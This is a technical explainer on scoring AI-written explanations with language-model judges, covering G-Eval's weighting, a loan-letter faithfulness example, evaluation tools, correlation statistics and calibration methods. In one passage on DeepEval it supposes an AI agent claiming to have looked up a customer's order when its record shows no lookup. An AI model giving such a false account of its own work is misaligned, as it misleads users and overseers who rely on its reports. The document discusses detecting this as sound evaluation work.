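Exact probabilities remove the sampling noise, but they only measure how the judge's probability is spread across the possible scores. A weighted score of 3.30 doesn't mean that the explanation is 66% faithful or that it has any particular chance of being true. The score also can't distinguish Bank A from Bank B if the judge is given only their identical letters.

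The average can also be a score that the judge considered unlikely. In the repaired rubric for the bank's letter, for example, a 3 requires an omission. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4 gives a weighted score of 3, even though it found no omission. The weighting assumes that the scores are equally spaced, so it works best when the anchors describe different amounts of one thing. For a rubric like the bank's, the user should keep the full set of probabilities as well as the average.

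### Applying the procedure to the loan letter

Liu and colleagues give their judge two texts, but the bank's judge needs four inputs to score faithfulness to the model: the application, the decision, the letter and the engineers' log of reruns.

The task introduction has to mention the log, because the model that writes the evaluation steps is given only the introduction and the criterion. If the bank's introduction described only an application and a letter, the model would probably write steps much like those for consistency: read the application, compare the letter with it, and assign a score. The bank would then unintentionally measure the letter's faithfulness to the application.

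For the criterion, the bank can use the definition, labels and scoring rules of the repaired rubric. Someone should then read the generated steps before fixing them for every letter. A suitable list would be:

> 1. For each rerun in the log, note which entry the engineers changed and whether the decision changed.
> 2. For each claim in the letter, find any rerun that tests it and label the claim.
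> 3. Check the letter against the log for omissions.
> 4. Apply the scoring rules to the labels and omissions.

The bank would then insert the four inputs for each letter, keeping the steps the same.

G-Eval's form needs a bigger change because it accepts only a score, without labels or quotations. Nobody could tell from a score of 2 which sentence the judge thought was false. The bank should have the judge fill in the labels and omissions first and the score last.

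The weighting has little effect when fixed rules turn the judge's labels into a score. Once the judge has written that two claims are corroborated and one is refuted, the rules allow only a 2, and a competent judge will give that score a probability close to 1. Any uncertainty was in the labels, so the probabilities worth saving are those for each label. A short program could apply the rules more reliably than the judge. Averaging the labels with the formula would require assigning them numbers, and it isn't obvious what number "inconclusive" should get, because an untested claim isn't halfway between true and false.

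Under the repaired rubric, the judge should also give no score if the log tests none of the claims. A program that averages only over digits could discard that answer. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.7 to "no score" and divides the other 0.3 among the numbers from 1 to 5. If the program rescales those five probabilities to add up to 1, it will report an ordinary-looking score for a letter that the judge probably wouldn't have scored. The form should therefore have the judge decide whether the letter can be scored before giving a number.

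### What current tools do

Several software tools now offer a metric called G-Eval, but they don't all follow the paper, and the differences affect what a score means.

DeepEval, a library for testing applications built on language models, runs more than 10 million G-Eval scorings a day, according to its G-Eval documentation. The user supplies either a criterion or a list of evaluation steps, and chooses which texts the judge sees. The judge, GPT-5.4 by default, scores on a scale from 0 to 10, and the user can attach a description to each band of scores. DeepEval then divides the weighted average by 10, according to Confident AI, the library's developer. DeepEval also returns a written reason with each score.

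If the user supplies only a criterion, DeepEval generates new steps on every run, so the judge may follow different steps for two letters scored on different days. DeepEval's developers say this is the usual cause of inconsistent scores. They recommend starting with a short criterion, inspecting the steps DeepEval generates from it, and then reusing those steps in later runs.

DeepEval can also give the judge a record of an AI agent's run, including each tool it called and what the tool returned. If an agent claims to have looked up a customer's order but the record contains no lookup, the judge can mark the claim false. The record doesn't show why the agent chose one action over another, so claims about its reasons would still need a test like the bank's reruns.

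Opik, a tool from the company Comet, stays closer to the original form of G-Eval. One version of its documentation shows a scoring prompt that ends "NO TEXT, ONLY SCORE". In the current version, the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 10, and Opik requests the 20 likeliest tokens, averages the scores among them and divides by 10. The documentation's main example is a faithfulness metric, which requires that an answer not introduce information beyond the given context. This metric measures faithfulness to the source, but someone choosing it by name could easily think it measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning.

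Opik's metric takes a single block of text and ignores any other inputs, so everything the judge needs has to go in that block. If an engineer put only the letter there and passed the log of reruns separately, the judge would score the letter without the log.

Kiln, a tool for building and testing AI systems, departs further from the paper. Its judge reasons through each item using the fixed evaluation steps before giving a score. Many people assume that G-Eval itself works this way.

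The judge may give some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as a space or the start of a sentence, and the formula doesn't cover this case. Kiln's published code drops these tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Without rescaling, a judge that gave 4% of its probability to other tokens would lower Letter X's score from 3.30 to 3.17, below Letter Y's 3.23, for a reason unrelated to the letter.

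Small programming choices can matter as much as the prompt. Kiln's judges can also answer "pass" or "fail", with "fail" worth 0. In the published code for the weighted score, a check meant to skip punctuation also skips any score of 0, so a "fail" answer produces an error instead of a 0. Kiln's plain-judge mode, which uses the judge's answer unweighted, handles "fail" correctly.

Other tools borrow the general design. Promptfoo makes one call to a model to generate the evaluation steps and another to score the output. Google Cloud's prompt templates for model-based evaluation include steps that people wrote in advance. One template for summaries has only two steps, which are essentially to assess the response against the criteria and score it by the rubric, so the descriptions of the five scores provide nearly all the guidance.

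### Which models still return probabilities

Many of the newest models no longer provide the probabilities that the scoring function needs. Developers call these "logprobs" because the software returns their logarithms.

OpenAI's models can return token probabilities only when they don't reason before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for these probabilities unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, so they can't be used for a score weighted directly by token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow it. A user may therefore have to choose between a stronger judge and one whose probabilities are visible.

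Turning reasoning off hasn't always been enough to get the probabilities G-Eval needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All the models returned the probability of the token they had written, but most failed when users requested two or more of the most likely tokens. The weighting needs these alternatives because the probability of a 3 doesn't show how likely the judge was to give a 2 or a 4. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4-mini still returned an error.

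In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the probabilities came back empty when the model had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. This could affect any tool that, like Kiln, has the judge answer in JSON.

Google has moved in the same direction. Dong (2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. More recently, the developer J_Kvt reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* described requests for token probabilities that had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model didn't support them.

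Anthropic's Claude models don't return token probabilities, according to Galileo's *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation*. Galileo, which sells evaluation software, lists Gemini among the models that do, but the forum reports suggest that newer Gemini models no longer do.

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the probabilities directly through its software. Some ready-made servers don't return them, and NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* includes a short script to check for this. With an open-weight judge, the provider also can't withdraw access to the probabilities halfway through a study.

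The simplest way to manage without probabilities is to accept the whole number the judge writes, as Kiln's plain-judge mode does, but this brings back the ties. Kiln's weighted mode stops with an error if the probabilities are missing, so users can't mistake an unweighted score for a weighted one. Opik's developers warn that newer GPT-5 models may not expose probabilities and that scores can vary when users switch judges. Opik's default judge is GPT-5 nano, so users should check whether their scores are weighted.

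Another option is to ask the judge to write down how likely each score is. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and explicit research quality score probabilities from ChatGPT*, tried this with ChatGPT 4o-mini on 96,800 journal articles and also calculated weighted scores from the token probabilities. Asking for a table of percentages made the scores substantially worse at tracking article quality. The percentages a model writes are generated text and need not match the probabilities it uses to choose a token.

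Liu and colleagues' own substitute, averaging repeated runs, works with any model whose answers vary. It requires scoring each item 20 times, which Galileo warns may be too slow for checking outputs before a release or in live use. A judge that reasons at length needs even more computation because it generates new reasoning on every run. OpenAI also tells developers in its guide to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they can't choose the temperature of 1 that Liu and colleagues used.

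### When the judge reasons first

Even if the probabilities are available, they mean something different once the judge has reasoned about the item. Call the judge's reasoning on one run *r*. The program then calculates

score(*r*) = Σ *p*(*sᵢ* | *r*) × *sᵢ*

where *p*(*sᵢ* | *r*) is the probability of a score given that particular reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so this deserves a 3", nearly all the probability will be on 3.

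Suppose a judge that reasons before scoring gives Letter X each score as often as in the table. In 45% of runs, its reasoning leads to a 3 and the weighted score is close to 3. In 30%, its reasoning leads to a 4 and the weighted score is close to 4. A single run might report 3.02, but the decimals reflect only the uncertainty left after the reasoning is complete, not the 30% chance that another run would produce a 4.

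To recover the average of 3.30, the user has to run the judge several times and average the results. With 20 runs, the standard error for this letter is about 0.21, almost the same as with whole-number scores. Reading the probabilities removes the randomness in choosing the final token, but most of the randomness is now in the reasoning.

Reasoning first can still be the better choice for the bank, since matching claims to a log takes several steps and the written labels let someone check the judge's work. The bank would then measure uncertainty by how often repeated runs disagree about a label. If 18 of 20 runs mark the postcode sentence as refuted, an engineer can check whether the judge misread the log in the other two.

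## Combining sentence scores and comparing them with human ratings

Under the repaired rubric, the judge labels each sentence of the loan letter, but a regulator comparing thousands of letters will want one score per letter. That score can change depending on how the letter is split into parts and how the parts' scores are combined. Whether the scores seem to match human ratings depends a good deal on the statistic used to compare them.

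### Splitting the text

Evaluators usually split a text into sentences, claims or, in a reasoning trace, steps. Software can separate sentences easily, but one sentence may contain several claims. "Income was too low and the credit history was short" makes two, and no single label fits if only one is true. Many evaluators therefore have a language model rewrite each sentence as a list of short claims that make sense on their own. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, did this with about 10,000 sentences from summaries and got roughly five claims per sentence. Malin and colleagues describe other methods that reduce a text to triples of subject, relation and object, or write questions about it and compare the answers found in the text with those found in the source. Steps in a reasoning trace are harder to separate, because a judge needs the earlier steps to check "so x is 4".

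Splitting text into claims seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims by hand. One claim misstated the original text, and 13 made sense only in context. A similar check for *VetScore* (2026), a method for verifying answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average. Splitting text into sentences can be less reliable if the text isn't ordinary prose. In one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that 33 of the 61 "sentences" they checked were fragments or too unclear to label.

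The way a text is split into units affects its score, even when the split contains no errors. Suppose a letter has two sentences, one making four true claims and the other making one false claim. It scores 50% if split into sentences and 80% if split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) raises this problem for FActScore, a metric that reports the share of a text's claims that a reference supports. Two such scores are comparable only if both texts were split by the same method.

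Finer splitting doesn't always help either. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), the effect varies by verifier. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved verification when each claim came with its own evidence and reliable labels, but could make it worse when the labels were noisy or the evidence was coarse. The bank's log suits claim-by-claim checking because each entry tests one factor.

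### Rules for combining the scores

If the parts have scores *s*₁ to *sₖ*, the common rules are:

- **Share supported:** the number of supported parts divided by *k*.
- **Mean:** (*s*₁ + … + *sₖ*) / *k*. This equals the share supported if every score is 0 or 1, but it also accepts scores in between.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the scores.
- **Any fault:** flag the whole text if at least one part fails. With scores of 0 and 1, this flags exactly the texts whose minimum is 0.

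In Bank B's letter, the three sentences about the decision, the income and the credit history are true, the one about the postcode is false, and nobody can test the one about standard steps. At Bank A, the postcode sentence is also true.

| Rule | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out the untestable sentence | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Mean, counting the untestable sentence as 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
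| Minimum, leaving out the untestable sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum, counting the untestable sentence as 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures include the opening sentence, which the repaired rubric skips because it only repeats the decision. Without that sentence, Bank B's means fall to 0.67 and 0.50. A bank can therefore raise its mean by adding true but obvious sentences. Ten more would raise Bank B's mean of 0.75 to 0.93. Adding such sentences can't raise the minimum, but a letter with one small error gets the same minimum of 0 as a letter that is false throughout.

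The minimum also magnifies the judge's own mistakes. Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, and that its errors on different sentences are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of *k* sound sentences is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, its errors are independent, and a letter is flagged if any of its sentences is. The judge will then wrongly flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-sentence letters. The rate is 23% for five sentences and 64% for twenty. To wrongly flag only 5% of sound ten-sentence letters, the judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per sentence.

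The judge's errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that misreads the log may get several sentences of the same letter wrong. This clustering means fewer letters contain an error than if errors were independent. If the judge got either every sentence in a letter wrong or none, it would wrongly flag 5% of letters, whatever their length.

Still, current judges make enough errors to affect the combined score. Zhang and colleagues labeled sentences in summaries and compared their labels with those of five open-weight judges. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with them on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. If its errors were independent and it wrongly flagged 10% of sound sentences, it would flag at least one sentence in 57% of sound eight-sentence summaries. The mean is much less sensitive, because one wrong flag among eight sentences lowers it only from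 1 to 0.88.

### Statistics for scores

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how close the judge's scores *x* and the human scores *z* come to a straight-line relationship:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*zᵢ* − *z̄*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)²)

Here *x̄* and *z̄* are the averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it is high when a judge puts items in the right order, even if the spacing between their scores is wrong.

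Kendall's correlation, *τ*, compares items two at a time. If the judge and the humans order *C* pairs the same way and *D* pairs in opposite ways, with no ties, then *τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*). A value of 0.5 means the judge and the humans agree on the order of three pairs in four.

Ties complicate this. A common version, *τ*_b, is

*τ*_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*ₕ)(*C* + *D* + *T*ⱼ))

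where *T*ₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores and *T*ⱼ the number tied only in the judge's. It gives no credit for tying two items that people also tied. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, illustrate the problem with six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it handles 14 of the 15 pairs correctly. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets only 9 pairs right because it separates items that people consider equal. Their *τ*_b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues recommend reporting the share of pairs a metric gets right, ties included, which is 93% for one and 60% for the other.

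Language-model judges often give tied scores. In the same study, a GPT-4 judge gave equal scores to 47% to 70% of pairs of translations of the same text. G-Eval's probability weighting breaks most ties, so whether the weighting appears to help can depend on the choice of statistic.

If a judge gives every item in a group the same score, all three correlations are undefined because their formulas divide by zero. Researchers usually drop such groups from the average, which can inflate it. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few wide bands, all the scores within each of its hardest groups became tied. Those groups were dropped, and the metric's average correlation rose sharply.

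### Statistics for labels

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes an alternative to correlating metric scores with human ratings. People label each summary or sentence as faithful or unfaithful, and researchers count how often the metric predicts the label.

Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects raw agreement for chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

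*P*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If one rater passes every letter and the other passes 70%, they agree on 70% of the letters, but *P*ₑ is also 70%, so kappa is 0. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports the same figures for two people marking a model's mathematics answers, and attributes the zero to unbalanced labels.

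F1 measures how well a judge finds faults. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unfaithful, recall is the share of unfaithful items that the judge flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 letters are unfaithful, and a judge flags 16 of them plus 8 of the 80 faithful ones. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. Its false-positive rate is 8/80, or 10%.

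F1 depends heavily on how common unfaithful letters are. If only 20 letters in 1,000 are unfaithful, the same judge will flag 16 of them and 98 sound ones, and its F1 will fall to 0.24 even though it judges letters as well as before. A judge that flags everything scores 0.89 on a set in which 80% of the letters are unfaithful. F1 should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate, which is 100% for a judge that flags everything.

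### Within one document, or between systems

A correlation also depends on which scores go into it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define the two usual versions. Suppose *N* systems each write about the same *M* documents, and let *xᵢⱼ* and *zᵢⱼ* be the judge's score and the human score for system *i* on document *j*. The summary-level correlation is calculated within each document and then averaged:

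*r*(summary) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ corr over *i* of (*xᵢⱼ*, *zᵢⱼ*)

The system-level correlation uses each system's average over all the documents:

*r*(system) = corr over *i* of ((1/*M*) Σⱼ *xᵢⱼ*, (1/*M*) Σⱼ *zᵢⱼ*)

The results can be completely different. In this invented example, three models (P, Q and R) each explain the same two loan decisions, and two judges score the explanations. Each cell gives the scores for the two explanations, followed by their average.

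| Model | Humans | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 4 (2.5) | 2, 2 (2) | 2, 5 (3.5) |
| Q | 3, 3 (3) | 3, 3 (3) | 3, 3 (3) |
| R | 5, 2 (3.5) | 4, 4 (4) | 4, 1 (2.5) |
| **Summary-level correlation** | | **0** | **1** |
| **System-level correlation** | | **1** | **−1** |

Judge 1 gives each model the same score for both decisions, as it might if it were responding to the model's writing style. Its averages rank the models correctly, but it ranks the explanations correctly for one decision and backwards for the other. Judge 2 ranks the explanations correctly for both decisions, but it exaggerates the differences on one and shrinks them on the other, so its averages rank the models backwards. A bank choosing which model should write its letters needs a judge with a high system-level correlation, while an applicant disputing one letter needs a judge that is right about individual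 letters.

Average scores usually agree with human ratings better than individual scores do, because errors cancel. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language-model judges with human raters on 300 samples of model behaviour. Correlations for single samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, and were substantially higher for the averages of the 25 models.

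System-level correlations are less certain than they look, though, because they rest on few systems. Using human ratings of 16 systems on 100 news articles, Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric. They also checked how often such intervals contained the correlation for held-out systems and articles. Intervals that allowed only for the choice of articles contained it 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% for intervals that allowed for the choice of both systems and articles.

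Including some very bad systems can also easily inflate a system-level correlation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores, which is the comparison people usually need to make, and found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to nearly 0.

### High correlation with generous scores

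Adding the same amount to every score leaves all three correlations unchanged. If people give three letters scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, all three correlations are 1, although every judge score is two points too high. With a pass mark of 3, people would pass one letter and the judge would pass all three.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings but a kappa of only 0.45. They tested 54 models as judges of whether answers matched a reference answer. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, as measured by kappa.

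The simplest way to check whether a judge is too generous is to average the difference between its scores and the human ones. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) scored 23.0 and 9.5 points above people on average. They also correlated weakly with people (0.28 and 0.34) but more strongly with each other (0.53), so comparing the judges with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations, the average size of the judge's errors, and its kappa on pass-or-fail decisions, because each measure can reveal a fault that the others miss.

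*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, points out that a constant offset in scores doesn't affect the ranking of models if the same judges score them all. A judge's generosity does matter to anyone who uses a cut-off, or who reads 0.9 as meaning that 90% of an explanation is faithful. Correlation can also understate how closely a judge agrees with people. If nearly all the letters deserve a 4 or a 5, the correlation can be low even when the judge's scores are never more than a point away from people's.

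### What the human ratings measure

People can supply ratings at each level. For a document-level rating, someone reads the source and the whole text and gives the text one label or score. For sentence-level labels, Zhang and colleagues put the source beside the summary, hid the judges' verdicts and the existing label, and marked each sentence as faithful, unfaithful or unclear. A system-level rating is normally the average rating of the system's outputs, or a ranking based on how often people prefer those outputs to another system's.

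Sentence-level labels take more work, so most benchmarks for faithfulness to the source have only one label per summary. By definition, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, so the summary should get the lowest of its sentence scores (the minimum rule). Zhang and colleagues tested whether the labels follow this rule. They had five judges mark every sentence in four benchmarks as 0 or 1, combined the marks by minimum and by mean, and correlated each result with the summary's label. The mean matched the labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. With Qwen3-32B as the judge on HaluEval, for example, the correlation was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

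Judge errors hurt the minimum more, so they could lower its correlation even if every rater followed the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the judges' error rate would have to be to explain the result, and all five judges were below it. They also reviewed summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful.

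The evidence is weaker than the headline result because both benchmarks with unanimous results have problems. In one, more than half of the checked sentences were unusable. The other, HaluEval, is half reference summaries, which count as faithful, and half hallucinated ones, so its labels may be little guide to how a person rates a whole summary. But the confirmed errors show that some "faithful" labels are wrong, and the pattern recurred within sentences. People had labelled one sentence faithful although it cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, the number in the source.

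This affects how to interpret any figure for agreement between a judge and human raters. If raters forgive one bad sentence in five, a judge that averages the sentence scores will match them better than one that takes the minimum, as the definition requires. Raters might well call Bank B's letter mostly faithful, and a judge that correctly gave it a minimum of 0 would then appear to be wrong.

Disagreement among raters also limits how highly a judge can correlate with their scores. Suppose each human score is the true quality plus a random error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. A perfect judge would correlate with either rater at √0.5, or 0.71, and with the average of three raters at 0.87. So a judge can agree with the average better than people agree with one another and still be far from perfect. In *M-GATE*, the average of three judges correlated with the average of three people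 at 0.78, slightly above the 0.71 between individual people. If the human errors were random in the same way, a perfect judge would have reached about 0.94.

But not all disagreement is random error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Most of the gap between the examiners' average kappa (0.47) and the models' (0.71) came from three answers to a question the regulations didn't address. Without those answers, the two groups were about equally consistent. Similarly, if half of a bank's raters count omissions as unfaithful and half don't, their average will represent neither standard, and no judge can learn the right answer from it.

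### Correcting the judge's scores

Calibration compares the judge's scores with human ratings on a sample, then adjusts the judge's scores on everything else. If the judge always scores two points higher than people do, subtracting two is enough.

For pass rates, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the judge passes a faithful letter and *q*₀ the chance that it fails an unfaithful one. If the judge passes a share *p* of all letters, the estimated share that is truly faithful is

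(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

With *q*₁ = 0.9, *q*₀ = 0.7 and *p* = 0.6, the answer is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This judge overestimates the share of faithful letters when the true share is below 75% and underestimates it when the true share is above 75%, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't work. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about *q*₀ and *q*₁. In one of their examples with these error rates, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points took about 200 human-labelled items.

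The correction depends on accurate human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if people make mistakes, *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure agreement with those people rather than with the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same error rates for several models without checking them. For example, a judge may be easier to fool when a letter is well written, and the better writer would then score higher even after the correction.

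### SLMEval and AutoMetrics

*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) corrects rankings of whole systems. The researchers had a small version of Llama 3.1 compare two models' replies to the same request and score each from 1 to 10. They also collected 360 comparisons from crowd workers for each of two tasks in a to-do-list app: writing a morning pep talk and recommending how to organise tasks.

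From the human comparisons, SLMEval gives each model *i* a weight *pᵢ*. The weights add up to 1, and wherever people preferred model *i* to model *j* in a share *P* of comparisons, they must satisfy

*pᵢ* ≥ *P* × (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

Many sets of weights may fit, so SLMEval picks the most even one, the set with the highest entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. Model *i* then beats model *j* if its weight times its score is higher than model *j*'s. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and people prefer A 60% of the time. The weights are then 0.6 and 0.4. If the judge gives A's reply a 6 and B's an 8, A still wins by 3.6 to 3.2. B has to score more than 1.5 times as high as A to win.

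On recommendations, SLMEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking, while G-Eval's was negative. On pep talks, SLMEval scored 0.48 and the better of two G-Eval versions scored 0.41. By Kendall's correlation, however, G-Eval was slightly ahead, 0.35 to 0.34. On a public set of chatbot comparisons, SLMEval predicted the human choice 58.8% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a GPT-4 method that cost about thirty times as much.

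The rankings covered only 11 models, so the 0.57 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.88 by the standard approximation. Daynauth and colleagues also don't report using separate comparisons to set the weights and to test the ranking, so some of the improvement may come from reusing people's judgments of the same models. A new model has no weight until people have compared it with others.

AutoMetrics looks for the criteria behind people's ratings. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe a procedure that starts from a task description and a small set of human ratings:

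1. A language model writes 17 candidate judges, most of them with a single criterion or a rubric.
2. A search over these candidates and a library of 48 existing metrics selects the 30 that seem most relevant.
3. A regression finds the combination that best follows the human ratings. It rescales each metric's scores to a common spread and gives more weight to metrics that vary more closely with the ratings. It then keeps the top five, recalculates their weights and removes any newly written judge whose weight is negative.
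4. A report lists the chosen metrics, their weights and how well they match people.

The regression uses partial least squares, which can handle overlapping metrics and almost as many metrics as ratings. It chooses the weights *w*, scaled to length 1, that maximise cov(*Xw*, *y*)², where *X* contains the metrics' scores and *y* the human ratings.

With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had the highest Kendall correlation with human ratings of the methods compared on all five tasks. For product descriptions it reached 0.38, against 0.27 for a judge given the original human instructions. A correlation of 0.38 still means ordering only about 69% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. For travel plans, AutoMetrics only narrowly beat the next method, 0.365 to 0.353. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its correlation on travel plans was −0.03, while the plain judge's was 0.20. About 80 ratings were enough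 for most of the benefit.

Ryan and colleagues also tested the metrics on texts that a language model had deliberately made worse. On three tasks, these texts got lower scores 81% to 98% of the time. They found that metrics built with one judge perform worse when another judge runs them, so a team that switches judges should repeat the whole procedure.

### What calibration cannot repair

Neither team tested its method on faithfulness, where the choice of human ratings matters most. If AutoMetrics learns from raters who read only the letters, 80 more ratings will just make it better at predicting which letters convince people.

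Calibration also can't supply a fact the judge lacked. Any adjustment based only on the judge's score treats Bank A and Bank B alike, because their letters are identical. SLMEval gives each system its own weight, so it could separate the banks, but only if the raters had seen the engineers' logs. Bank B's weight would then lower the scores of all its letters, including the accurate ones.

A better approach is to calibrate against letters that the engineers have tested. The correction for pass rates could then estimate how many of a bank's letters are faithful, if unfaithful letters tend to look different from faithful ones. But the postcode sentence looks the same whether it is true or false. If the judge passes it with the same probability *a* in both cases, then *q*₁ = *a* and *q*₀ = 1 − *a*, so *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is zero and the formula divides by zero. More labelled letters won't help, and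 the engineers will have to use their own reruns to estimate how often the sentence is false.

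## How well the scores agree with human ratings

Few researchers can check a judge against anything like the engineers' reruns. Most compare its scores with ratings from people who read the same texts, as Liu and colleagues did when they introduced G-Eval. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but their tests of G-Eval's separate parts are still useful to anyone who copies the design.

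### G-Eval's results in 2023

The main test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries generated by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Consistency is the closest of these to faithfulness. Liu and colleagues report summary-level correlations, which measure how well the scores match the human ratings across summaries of the same article.

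With GPT-4 as the judge, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.514 across the four qualities and was 0.507 for consistency. UniEval, a smaller model that evaluates texts by answering questions about them, reached 0.474 and 0.446. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, reached 0.192 and 0.160. GPT-4's Kendall correlation for consistency was 0.425, which was better than earlier metrics and means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 71% of pairs as people did.

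A second benchmark, QAGS, covers only consistency. GPT-4's average Spearman correlation there was 0.611, against 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for GPT-3.5. On summaries that mostly reuse the article's wording, an older metric called BARTScore nearly matched GPT-4 by Spearman correlation (0.680 against 0.685) and exceeded it by Pearson correlation (0.735 against 0.631). On summaries that reword the article more freely, BARTScore's Spearman correlation fell to 0.159, while GPT-4's was 0.537.

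The stronger model, GPT-4, didn't always agree with human ratings better than GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues also scored whether dialogue replies were grounded in a supplied fact, another form of faithfulness to the source, and there GPT-3.5 agreed slightly better, 0.567 to 0.551.

### How much each part of G-Eval adds

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. These are the results for consistency, with GPT-4 as the judge:

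| Version | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.507 | 0.425 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.501 | 0.459 |
| Without evaluation steps | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| Bare prompt | 0.421 | 0.344 |

The bare prompt asks only for a score from 1 to 5, without a task introduction, a definition or steps. The full method beats it by 0.086, and the method without the steps beats it by 0.072. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human-written task introduction and definition of consistency. The steps, which GPT-4 wrote, added the other 0.014.

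That difference is too small to rely on, and the 0.006 gain from probability weighting is even smaller. If the true correlation is about 0.5, the correlation measured on one article with 16 summaries has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the average over 100 articles has a standard error of about 0.02. Some of this error cancels out when two versions score the same summaries, but the averages alone don't show how much, and Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

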